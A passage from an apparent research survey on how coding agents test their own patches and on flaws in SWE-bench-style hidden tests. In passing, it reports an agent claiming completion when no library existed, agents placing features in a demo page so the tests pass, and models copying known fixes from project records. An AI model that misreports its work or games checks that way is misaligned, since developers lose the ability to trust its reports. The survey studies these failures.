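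Unlike the models in these experiments, an agent working on an issue is also warned, in the issue itself, that the current behaviour is wrong. If the agent still copies the buggy output into a test, running the test before fixing the code will reveal the mistake.

That check does not work when the agent copies the expected output from its own faulty patch. Suppose the buggy version of `longest` crashes on an empty list and the patch makes it return `""`. A test that expects `""` fails before the patch and passes after it, just as a good test would, but it fails on the reference fix. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* lists this pattern among the errors models make when they write tests for a repair.

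### Tests that replace the real code

A test can also miss a fault because it never runs the faulty code. Developers often replace a slow or unpredictable component, such as a database, with a mock object that returns whatever the test's author specifies. If the fault is in the replaced component, the test cannot detect it. A model that writes a mock also has to guess both how the real component behaves and what the final result should be.

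Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.25 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The difference was smaller within individual repositories. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for the rest. In those with 10 to 49, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. They identified mocks mainly by searching for names such as "mock" and "fake", and did not measure whether the tests missed more faults.

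Some mocks make a test stricter. In an example from *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a payment function should contact the bank exactly twice. A faulty version contacts it three times but returns the same result, so a test that checks only the result passes. A mock that records the calls exposes the extra one.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) reports five confirmed cases, found in a search of 2,283 agent submissions, in which a patch passed a check that used simulated components but failed the real one. In django-15666, the check loaded the real Django, but a mock supplied the query results, so the code that orders the query never ran. All five simulated checks also passed on the original buggy code. The search looked for particular code patterns, so its results don't show how common the problem is.

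### Passing every check without building what was asked

Even accurate tests can miss part of a request. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) asked agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for Angular, a web framework. The original table passed all 222 tests of its behaviour. The tests operated the table through a demonstration page, since a library has no visible behaviour until a page uses it.

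In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run these tests and see which ones failed, but could not read their code. Eleven of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the agent had written at least one of four main features, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. One GPT-5.5 run produced no library, although the agent reported that the work was complete.

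The researchers confirmed this by disabling library code. In one GPT-5.5 run, disabling the code for resizing columns left all 29 resizing tests passing. In a Claude run whose page did use the library, the same change made 12 of them fail. The tests correctly checked how the table behaved, but not whether the library's code produced that behavior.

In the other six runs, the agents had no access to the 222 tests and had to decide for themselves how to check their work. They built real libraries, but 33 to 74 of the required behaviours were missing or wrong in each. Their own tests checked pieces of code in isolation and did not cover the interactive behaviour. In one run, where the library failed 33 of the 222 tests, Claude had considered testing the table in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

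## What the logs of repair agents show

The loops in the earlier experiments sent a patch back for revision whenever it failed a test. Most repair agents instead choose which checks to run, interpret the results themselves and decide when to stop. Their logs record every command, and studies from 2025 and 2026 used these logs to find out what agents' own checks can establish and whether the checks change the outcome.

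### Replaying a check on three versions of the code

Xu and Wu measured what a passing check shows about the bug. They defined a check as any command an agent ran to see how its patch behaved, whether it was an existing test, a new test file or a throwaway script. Their system saved every check from the agent's first edit to the program onwards, along with the state of the code when the check ran. An automatic classifier picked out the checks and matched an author's labels on 93% of 111 sampled commands.

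The system then separated the agent's test code from its changes to the program and ran the test code on three versions: the buggy version, the candidate patch as it stood when the agent ran the check, and the reference fix. The run on the candidate patch only confirms that the original result is repeatable. The other two runs determine which of four roles each passing check has.

| Role of a passing check | Buggy version | Reference fix | Number of checks | Share |
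|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the bug and accepts the reference fix | Fails | Passes | 1,007 | 39.5% |
| Specific to the candidate patch | Fails | Fails | 370 | 14.5% |
| Regression only | Passes | Passes | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| Misleading | Passes | Fails | 30 | 1.2% |

For the faulty function `longest` from the previous section, the test that expects `None` for an empty list detects the bug, the test on ordinary words is regression-only, and the test that expects an empty string is misleading. If the agent wrote a patch that raised an error for an empty list and a test that expected that error, the test would be specific to the candidate patch, because the buggy version and the reference fix would both fail it.

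The agent used GPT-5.6-sol, another version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on 110 tasks from 64 repositories. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub issues filed after the model's training data ended. The 643 completed runs contained 3,730 checks. Of these, 2,548 passed on the candidate patch and gave results that could be compared across the buggy version, the candidate patch and the reference fix. Most of the rest failed on the candidate patch. Others could not run properly on the buggy version or the reference fix, for example because they imported a function that existed only in the agent's patch.

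### What the passing checks could show

Of the 2,548 comparable passing checks, 46.0% also passed on the buggy version, so they could not distinguish the bug from its repair. Such checks can still be useful for showing that the agent has not broken anything else, but they are a problem when the agent has no other evidence. Xu and Wu use the term "inadequate closure" for cases where an agent submits a patch after at least one comparable check has passed, but all the comparable checks that passed would also have passed on the buggy version. This happened in 23.8% of the runs in which the agent worked undisturbed, while in 72.9% of them at least one check did distinguish the bug.

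The 46.0% covers all runs, including some in which the researchers prompted the agent to think about its checks, so the share may be somewhat higher in runs without such prompts. However, the count excludes everything before the first edit, so it leaves out a script that an agent used to reproduce the bug at the start and never ran again.

It is also unclear how the study classifies scripts that print a value for the model to read but have no pass/fail condition. The study includes them among the checks, but the codebook with the detailed rules is not public. If such a script passes whenever it runs without an error, it would pass on the buggy version too, even if it printed a wrong value there and the right value after the patch. The study would then count a useful observation as regression-only.

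Of the 1,377 checks that distinguished the bug, 370 (26.9%) rejected the reference fix. Xu and Wu attribute this to the checks' dependence on details of the agent's own patch. Some may harmlessly require one of several acceptable behaviours. But a misreading shared by the patch and the check, such as a mistaken belief that `longest` should raise an error, produces the same pattern, and replaying the check cannot separate the two cases. In both, the check would reject the developers' own fix if someone later used it to choose among patches.

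The roles also helped to predict success. Given one resolved run and one unresolved run, a statistical model that used only general facts about the task ranked the resolved run higher about 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding information about the checks raised this to 69%. Better checks may not have caused the success, since a bug that is easy to test may also be easy to fix.

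### Telling the agent whether its check detects the bug

An agent could avoid inadequate closure by running each check on the buggy version, but the ordinary tool loop does not do this automatically. Xu and Wu tested whether giving the agent the result would help. They ran every task twice under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent received no messages. In the second, it received a generic reminder after each new passing check that a pass may cover only part of the issue, with advice to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported behaviour. In the third, the system immediately reran the check on the buggy version and told the agent whether it passed there too, then gave similar advice.

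| | No message | Generic reminder | Result on the buggy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with inadequate closure | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Runs with a check that distinguished the bug | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Resolved rate | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The replay result cut inadequate closure by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Before the experiment, the researchers had set 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice, and it is unclear from the data whether the true effect is that large. The replays took a median of 11 seconds per run.

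With the feedback, the agent gathered better evidence but hardly resolved more issues. Its resolved rate was 0.5 percentage points higher than with the reminder, with a confidence interval from −3.7 to +4.7. A large gain was unlikely because the feedback changed the closure status of only about 8% of runs. If a third of those runs would otherwise have ended in a wrong patch, as in the experiment overall, correcting all of them would have added less than three points. The experiment can't rule out an effect of that size, which lies within the confidence interval.

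The same table shows how often, at minimum, a failed repair came with a check that distinguished the bug. Of the runs without messages, 72.9% contained such a check but only 65.9% ended with a patch that passed the hidden tests, so at least 7% had the check and still left the issue unresolved. With feedback from the replays, the minimum rises to 16%. Some of these checks may have passed on an earlier version of the patch that the agent later changed. Even so, an agent can learn to write checks that fail before its edit and pass afterwards without getting closer to the intended behaviour. The check may cover too little of the issue, as in django-13512, or rest on the same misreading of the issue as the patch.

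### Another model and a stricter procedure

Xu and Wu repeated the experiment twice on 20 of the tasks. The first repeat kept GPT-5.6-sol but required the agent to submit a plan before starting and complete a verification phase before submitting its patch. When the agent received no messages, 8.3% of these runs ended in inadequate closure, compared with 18.9% on the same tasks under the free procedure. That left little room for the feedback to help, and its advantage over the reminder was three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

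The second repeat used the free procedure again, but with a different model, GPT-5.6-terra. Of the undisturbed runs, 40.5% ended in inadequate closure, so the rate for GPT-5.6-sol should not be generalized to all agents. The reminder lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points. Adding the replay result brought no further improvement, but that estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 16 points better to 21 points worse.

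From this, Xu and Wu conclude that the reminder applies more widely and uses fewer resources, since it needs no replays. The evidence for this is thin. In the main experiment, the reminder's own effect was 3.2 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. The repeat with GPT-5.6-terra had fewer than 40 runs per condition. The best-supported result is narrower. Under the free procedure, GPT-5.6-sol improved its checks when shown how they behaved on the buggy version.

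### Printing values and asserting them

Agents sometimes write a test to see a value rather than to get a pass or fail result. Chen, Peng and colleagues, whose counts of test files appeared earlier, also distinguished two kinds of statement in those files: assertions, which stop the program with an error if a condition is false, and print statements, which display a value the program has computed. For the function above, `assert longest([]) is None` is an assertion and `print(longest([]))` is a print statement.

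Across the five models that wrote enough files to compare, prints outnumbered assertions by five to one, 44,196 to 8,796. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and five assertions on the issues it resolved with the help of test files. Between 70% and 78% of each model's prints showed returned results, intermediate values or the contents of objects. Most of the remaining prints showed errors or whether an operation had succeeded.

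The difference matters because an assertion fixes the expected result in advance. More than half of each model's assertions required one exact value, which a model can get wrong if it misreads the issue. With a print, the model gets the value first and then judges whether it looks right. If the value is surprising, the model can check it against the issue again before changing the code. But this judgment still depends on having the correct expected value. If the model wrongly expects `longest([])` to return an empty string, it will accept an empty string as correct.

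Writing more tests was not associated with resolving more issues. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of its runs and resolved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. This comparison is weak evidence because the models differ in much besides testing. Within a single model, though, test files were nearly as common on unresolved issues as on resolved ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, created them on 80% of unresolved issues and 85% of resolved ones.

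When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.5 times on issues they failed to resolve, compared with 4.8 times on issues they resolved. They also spread the test writing over a longer part of the run on unresolved issues. Hard issues probably cause both the extra testing and the failures, so these averages do not show that testing did harm.

### Asking for more tests or fewer

To vary the amount of testing directly, Chen, Peng and colleagues changed the agent's instructions and reran four of the models on all 500 tasks. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file. They removed the prompt's line about testing edge cases for Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, which normally write many test files, and told both models not to create test files or scripts. The study covers 5,000 runs, including the 3,000 original ones.

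| Model | Instruction | Tasks on which the model changed as asked | Resolved before | Resolved after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

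Telling the models to write tests, or not to, produced no statistically significant change in the number of issues they resolved. Their use of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) changed much more. GPT-5.2 produced 20% more output tokens when told to write tests. When told not to, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% fewer input tokens and DeepSeek read 33% fewer.

This null result does not establish that agents do equally well without test files. The intervals for the two discouraged models include serious losses of around six points. Both models also had a net loss, together gaining 91 issues and losing 113. Chance would produce such a split fairly often, but a real loss remains possible.

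Each model ran only once per task under each instruction. GPT-5.2 resolved 359 issues both times, but it resolved 27 that it had missed before and missed 27 that it had resolved. Without a second run under the original prompt, it is impossible to tell how many of those 54 issues changed because of the tests and how many changed because of ordinary variation between runs. Some of the original runs also used a different release of the agent or accessed the model through a different provider, so Chen, Peng and colleagues caution against attributing the differences to the prompt alone.

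The main limitation is that the experiment varied only the creation of test files, and the models could still check their patches in other ways. The result therefore provides little evidence about an agent that never runs the program.

### Repairing without running the program

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried that more drastic restriction in *To Run or Not to Run*. They first counted test runs in 7,745 public logs and found an average of 8.8 per task. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file in mini-SWE-agent, but it still ran tests about twice per task, so it did not get its good results without running tests.

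They then gave three agents the same 200 issues, the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the full benchmark. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Under one condition, the agents could run anything. Under another, the instructions forbade tests and project scripts, and the researchers did not install the projects' dependencies. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved.

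| Agent and benchmark | No running of the program | Free running |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 14 |

Letting the two commercial agents run the program freely raised the share of issues they resolved by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. When Claude Code was banned from running the program, it used less than half as many tokens and took about half the time. It still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue, usually without getting a usable result. When the researchers blocked the commands outright on the Verified issues, it resolved 63% of them, four percentage points less than when it could run the program freely.

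Part of the explanation is that the agents usually found the right file by reading. On the issues they resolved both with and without running code, Claude Code and Codex edited at least one of the correct files more than 95% of the time in either condition. They also revised their work less than people usually assume of a repair loop, and more than half of their runs contained only one edit. When the agents could run code freely, Claude Code changed its code after a test on 67.5% of issues, but Codex did so on only 31%.

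The result may depend on the benchmark. Models may have seen these old fixes in training, and an agent that remembers a fix has little need to test it. Lin and colleagues argue against this explanation, noting that an agent's patches under the two conditions were seldom identical and that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ended before SWE-bench Verified was released. Neither argument is conclusive, because a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently each time, and the fixes had been public for years before the benchmark appeared (django-12308 dates from 2020). Testing might help more on new issues in unfamiliar code.

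### Failed repairs with passing checks

Lin and colleagues also looked at the issues that agents failed to resolve under both conditions, to see whether the agents' own checks had detected the failure. When Claude Code ran any check after its first edit, at least one passed in 65 of 80 cases (81%). The same was true in all 52 cases for Codex, but in only 10 of 90 for OpenCode, because its model seldom produced a patch and a check that worked together.

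These percentages may depend on which failed issues are counted. The paper bases them on 84 failed issues for Claude Code and 55 for Codex, but elsewhere counts 58 and 48 issues that failed under both conditions. If the larger groups contain the smaller ones, and all the extra issues had a passing check, the share could be as low as 39 of 58 (67%) for Claude Code and 45 of 48 (94%) for Codex.

One passing check is also easy to get. It might be an old test unrelated to the bug, and the agent may have run it before its final edit. Agents that succeed will nearly always have had a passing check too, so checks are a useful signal only if they pass more often on resolved issues than on unresolved ones.

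The paper's counts allow that comparison, excluding checks that crashed because of the environment or gave no clear result. For Claude Code, 73% of the remaining checks passed, both on issues it resolved under both conditions and on issues it did not resolve. For Codex, the figures were 79% and 83%. In the notation of the theory section, t and f were about equal, so a typical pass hardly changed the odds that the patch was correct. These figures weight every check during the repair equally. A check can correctly fail halfway through a good repair, so the agent's last check may well be more informative than the average one.

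*FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents on building evolving features in successive stages. This is a different job from fixing one bug, but the agents' final results on their own tests also only weakly predicted the hidden test results. In 161 groups of runs on the same stage, some runs ended with the agent's own tests passing and others with them failing. The runs that ended with a pass passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those that ended with a failure. A pass was least reliable after a mistake in the previous stage, when only 24.5% of the stages that ended with passing tests were correct. Agents rarely noticed their earlier errors, so they built the next feature, and presumably its tests, on top of them.

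### Why published overfitting rates differ

An older study, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Buratti and colleagues, 2025), analysed logs of Agentless and SWE-agent, each run with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent is the more fully featured predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, and it lets the model decide each step. The researchers called a patch overfitted if it passed the agent's own test for the bug but failed the hidden tests. The rate was 17–26% for SWE-agent and 4–5% for Agentless.

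Ceka and colleagues' figures for Agentless are far below the 21.8% that Ahmed and colleagues measured for it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mainly because the two studies used different denominators. Ahmed and colleagues divided the number of wrong patches that passed the generated test by the number of all patches that passed it. Ceka and colleagues divided it by the number of tasks for which the agent produced a patch, whether or not the patch passed. If an agent writes one patch for each of 100 tasks, and ten patches pass its test but five of those are wrong, the overfitting rate is 50% by the first method and 5% by the second.

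Recalculating the later study's rates with the second method brings them closer to the older study's. Of 449 Claude patches, 50 (11%) were false passes before refinement and 64 (14%) were false passes afterwards. These rates fall between those for Agentless and SWE-agent in the older study. The remaining differences could have several causes, since the two studies used different models and test generators.

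The common denominator also makes the gap between the two agents ambiguous. Agentless's low rate of false passes could come from trustworthy tests or from tests that pass almost nothing. Its patches passed their own tests less often than SWE-agent's did, and an agent whose patches seldom pass cannot have many false passes. Ceka and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that a structured procedure validates patches more reliably, but the study would need to divide by the passing patches only to show how far a developer can trust a pass.

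The researchers' method for identifying passing tests adds to the uncertainty. Agentless prints fixed phrases such as "Issue resolved", which a program can find in the log. SWE-agent has no such format, so the researchers counted any new Python file the agent ran as a test for the bug and searched the log for signs that the problem had appeared or gone away. The paper gives SWE-agent's overfitting rate as 17–26% in one place and 18–30% in another.

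Only 41–57% of these tests reproduced the bug on the buggy version, so the rest could not have shown that a patch worked. In another trial, with Claude Sonnet 4, Agentless wrote up to 40 tests for each of 50 issues at three settings of randomness. For 11 issues, no test reproduced the bug at any setting, which Ceka and colleagues attribute to vague issue descriptions. More attempts mostly repeated the same failure, as the theory predicts when every test comes from one reading of the issue.

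### How far their own tests mislead agents

The logs support two interpretations. The first is that agents are misled by their tests, much as the theory suggests, and stop after collecting passes that would have occurred anyway. The second is that agents use tests mainly to observe how the program behaves. They write more print statements than assertions and may disregard a result that does not fit the issue, so a wrong test influences them less than it would in a loop that enforces test results.

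The main evidence for the second reading is that the resolved rate barely changed when models wrote more test files, wrote fewer, or could not run the program at all. But of the two kinds of test error, this evidence bears only on false failures. If an agent writes a wrong patch and its test passes, the agent submits the patch. It would probably have submitted the same patch without the test, so the issue stays unresolved either way. False passes therefore have almost no effect on a comparison between agents that test and agents that don't. The comparison measures the net effect of correct failures that lead an agent to repair a wrong patch and false failures that lead it to spoil a correct one.

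The logs suggest that false failures do little harm. Of the 400 issues that Lin and colleagues gave to Claude Code and Codex, the agents resolved 21 only when they could run the program and 16 only when they couldn't. Even if test feedback caused all 16 losses, it spoiled only 4% of the issues, and some of those losses must be ordinary variation between runs. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly ten points in the enforced loop on short problems. The agents' freedom to ignore a test may explain the difference, but so may the newer models and different tasks. Codex usually left its code unchanged after running a test, so feedback could hardly have spoiled many of its fixes.

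Looking at printed values gives less protection against false passes. In django-12308, if the agent had printed the page's output for one simple dictionary, it would have seen valid JSON and accepted its fix, as it did when its generated test passed. Some agents succeed without checking their fix at all. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 122 "lucky passes", runs that resolved an issue by a doubtful process. In 19 of them, the agent found a fix within eight steps and never checked it, so it would not have noticed if the patch was wrong.

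The theory's warning about false passes therefore still applies to agents that choose their own checks. False passes have little effect on these agents' benchmark scores, but they mislead anyone who relies on them. The figures from Xu and Wu suggest that in about a quarter of cases where GPT-5.6-sol reports that its tests succeeded, every comparable passing check would also have succeeded before the agent changed anything.

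## How far the hidden tests can be trusted as the measure

All the overfitting rates reported so far rely on the hidden tests to determine whether a patch is correct. But developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, and the tests can give the wrong result for other patches. They may pass an incorrect patch. If that patch also passed the generated test, it isn't counted as overfitted, and the reported rate is too low. The hidden tests may also fail a correct patch because it lacks a detail that the issue never mentioned. If it passed the generated test, it is wrongly counted as overfitted, which makes the rate too high.

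### Wrong patches that pass the hidden tests

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches from three agents that had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's whole test suite and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed with their fix, so a patch can break behaviour that another file checks and still count as a success.

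To find subtler errors, the researchers built PatchDiff, which uses an LLM to compare a patch with the reference fix and write tests that pass on one and fail on the other. It found such a test for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference in behaviour is not necessarily an error, so the researchers read a sample of 77 of these patches. They judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify how the code should behave where the two versions differed.

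One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. An undecided patch was for the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to a file. With the patch, a reloaded figure has lost its canvas, the object that renders it. The reference fix keeps the canvas available, although the only change requested in the issue was to stop the crash.

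Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all accepted patches are wrong, and accepting them raised the agents' resolved rates by about six percentage points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct, and if all of those were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. More testing would not narrow that range much, because the uncertainty comes from the wording of the issues.

Two other studies added tests to the benchmark. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extend the developers' test files, then ran the new tests on the reference fix and on accepted patches. Two of the researchers reviewed each case where the results differed. They found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks, and 92 of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks were wrong. In one task from a similar collection, the plotting library seaborn needed to handle missing data in either of two inputs.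 The hidden test covered only data missing from both, so a patch passed even though it crashed when only one input was incomplete.

The same study found that the scoring program, which reads test results from a log, misread the names of tests whose log entries spanned two lines. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches, nearly as many as the new tests did.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively for gaps in the existing tests. GPT-5 wrote tests to cover the code that the reference fix affects. It then wrote deliberately faulty variants of the fix that still passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches (19.8%) from the 30 highest-scoring agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same patches.

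Stronger tests find more errors, but they can also require more unstated details. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all their tests and found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected these tests by hand before arriving at the 2,184. Without those 53 tasks, the total is 1,683, or 15%.

Some of the other rejections are debatable too. One Django issue was a request to pass the database password to a command-line program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The new test supplies a password that isn't a string. The reference fix converts it to a string, but 25 accepted patches do not. The study counts these patches as wrong, although its summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords.

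### Correct patches that fail the hidden tests

In its February 2026 statement, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required implementation details that a correct patch doesn't need. In 18.8%, they checked functionality the issue didn't request.

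The hidden tests for one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails before the tests check its behaviour. In a SymPy task, the developers' change fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% share of flawed tasks does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up 16% of the 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a lower share, 5–10%.

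Even when a task is flawed, a patch that fails it may be incorrect. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a change submitted for review.) The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues. The sample was small and not random, and maintainers may reject a working patch for its style, so valid patches could be more common among the failures than this result suggests.

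Newer benchmarks have similar problems. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder collection with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Overly strict tests were one of the main faults, but human reviewers most often chose inadequate coverage as the problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. On a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the *SWE-ABS* method lowered resolved rates by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

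### Correcting a measured overfitting rate

Suppose 100 patches pass a generated test and 22 of them fail the hidden tests, close to the 21.8% that Ahmed and colleagues measured. Let a be the share of the 78 accepted patches that are actually wrong, and b the share of the 22 rejected patches that are actually correct. The true number of wrong patches is then

22 + 78a − 22b

The table gives this number for some illustrative values of a and b.

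| Accepted patches that are wrong (a) | b = 0% | b = 20% | b = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| 10% | 30 | 25 | 21 |
| 20% | 38 | 33 | 29 |

Wrongly accepted patches affect the total more than wrongly rejected ones, because 3.5 times as many patches were accepted as rejected. If 10% of the accepted patches are wrong, 35% of the rejected ones would have to be correct to keep the total at 22.

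Even when the two errors nearly cancel, the hidden tests still mislabel individual patches. With a at 10% and b at 40%, the total number of overfitted patches is 21, but about nine of the 22 patches labelled as overfitted are correct, and about eight of the 78 accepted ones are wrong. If a researcher read only those 22 to learn why patches overfit, about two in five would be correct patches that can't help answer the question.

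The audits do not give exact values for a and b. Their estimates of 11% and 20% describe all accepted patches, but the 78 here also passed a generated test. That test should have removed some of the wrong patches, though only a few if it omits the same inputs as the hidden tests. Similarly, the 22 rejected patches are more likely to be correct than other rejected patches if the generated test is informative. Both effects lower the corrected total, but the audits do not show by how much.

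### Requirements that the tests leave out

A patch can fix the issue and still be unacceptable to the project. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches and 47 of the original human fixes, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes. After adjusting for that rate, METR found that their acceptance rate for the AI patches was 24 percentage points below the hidden-test score. It concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the hidden tests.

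That half is not an estimate of a, because an overfitting rate should count only patches that fail to fix the issue or that break other code, and many of the maintainers' objections to AI patches concerned code quality. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the fixes that the projects had merged. The agents, whose newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had no chance to respond to the reviews, a chance that human contributors normally get.

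For *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected requests from real code reviews and used an LLM agent to build 303 tasks around them in other projects. Each task has a planted bug, one set of tests for the bug and another for the request. In one task, the data library pandas should raise an error when it cannot export a type of data, and the added requirement is that the message name the type.

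Of the 644 patches from four models that passed the tests for the bug, 221 (34%) failed the tests for the added requirement, even though the agent had been told about it. For GPT-5.5, the share was 30% when the agent was told about the requirement and 45% when it was not. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary issues, because the researchers kept only tasks in which a natural fix could meet one requirement and miss the other. But they do show that stating a requirement does not ensure that an agent will meet it. All four models also fixed fewer of the planted bugs when they had the extra requirement to satisfy.

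### Remembered fixes

A model that memorized a benchmark's fix during training can write a better patch, and probably a better test, than it would for a new issue. Both effects make overfitting look rarer than it would be in everyday use.

A model that remembers the original fix can also pass tests that demand details missing from the issue. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around that time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. A model with equal skill but no memory of the fixes would fail more of these tasks, and some of its correct patches would count as overfitted.

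Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how common such memories are. They showed each issue to a model piece by piece, without giving it access to the code, and checked whether it supplied details they had not yet revealed. Every model did so for more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and every model recalled parts of the actual patch or tests for more than 18%.

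They then disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting some of it, without changing what the programs did. The four models' resolved rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, mostly because of the new names. Unfamiliar names could also make code harder to understand for a model with no memory of it. As a control, the researchers disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its resolved rate stayed at 17.3%. This supports the explanation that the models had relied on memory, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. The model had lost about a quarter of its successes on the older benchmark. A similar loss here would be about five tasks, which chance variation could hide.

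An agent can also look up a fix it does not remember. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Which comparisons survive

Hidden tests can still show which of two methods is better, even if both scores are wrong. Let r be the true share of tasks that a method solves, T the chance that the hidden tests pass a correct patch, and F the chance that they pass an incorrect one. The measured resolved rate is

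rT + (1 − r)F = F + r(T − F)

Let T be the share of correct patches that pass the hidden tests, and F the share of incorrect patches that pass. If T and F are the same for both methods, the measured difference between the methods is the true difference multiplied by T − F. For example, if T is 95% and F is 25%, true repair rates of 50% and 60% would be measured as 60% and 67%. Both measured rates are too high, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the better method still scores higher.

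Hidden tests are best for comparing two methods when the same model attempts the same tasks with both. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired its HumanEval programs, it scored 15 points higher with true tests than with its own, and errors in the hidden tests are unlikely to explain such a large gap. When two methods submit an identical patch for a task, any scoring error affects both equally. For small differences, such as the net gain of five tasks from refinement in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, researchers can therefore limit manual checks to the patches whose results changed.

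The comparison becomes unreliable if one method's mistakes are harder to detect. An agent that revises its patches until they pass generated tests may remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones. F is then higher for that method, and part of its apparent gain is false.

The hidden tests are even less reliable for comparing different agents. In data from Wang and colleagues, the gap between two agents fell from 7.2 points to 2.2 when the researchers removed every patch that behaved differently from the reference fix, including some correct ones. With the *SWE-ABS* tests, all 30 agents changed rank and the leader fell to fifth. The old and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.82, so the broad order changed less than the order of agents a point or two apart.

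Overfitting rates are hardest to compare across benchmarks or model generations, because test coverage, unstated requirements and memorised fixes all vary. Memorised fixes can also hide a real difference between two methods that use the same model, which may have happened when Lin and colleagues compared agents that could run the program with agents that could not.

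## Filtering out weak tests and doubtful patches

A repair system can discard a bad test before it influences a patch, and a doubtful patch before a developer sees it. The test filter can use only the issue and the buggy version, while the patch filter can also use the candidate patch. Neither can use the reference fix, but researchers have it, so they can count the errors that each filter misses.

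### Tests that run and fail

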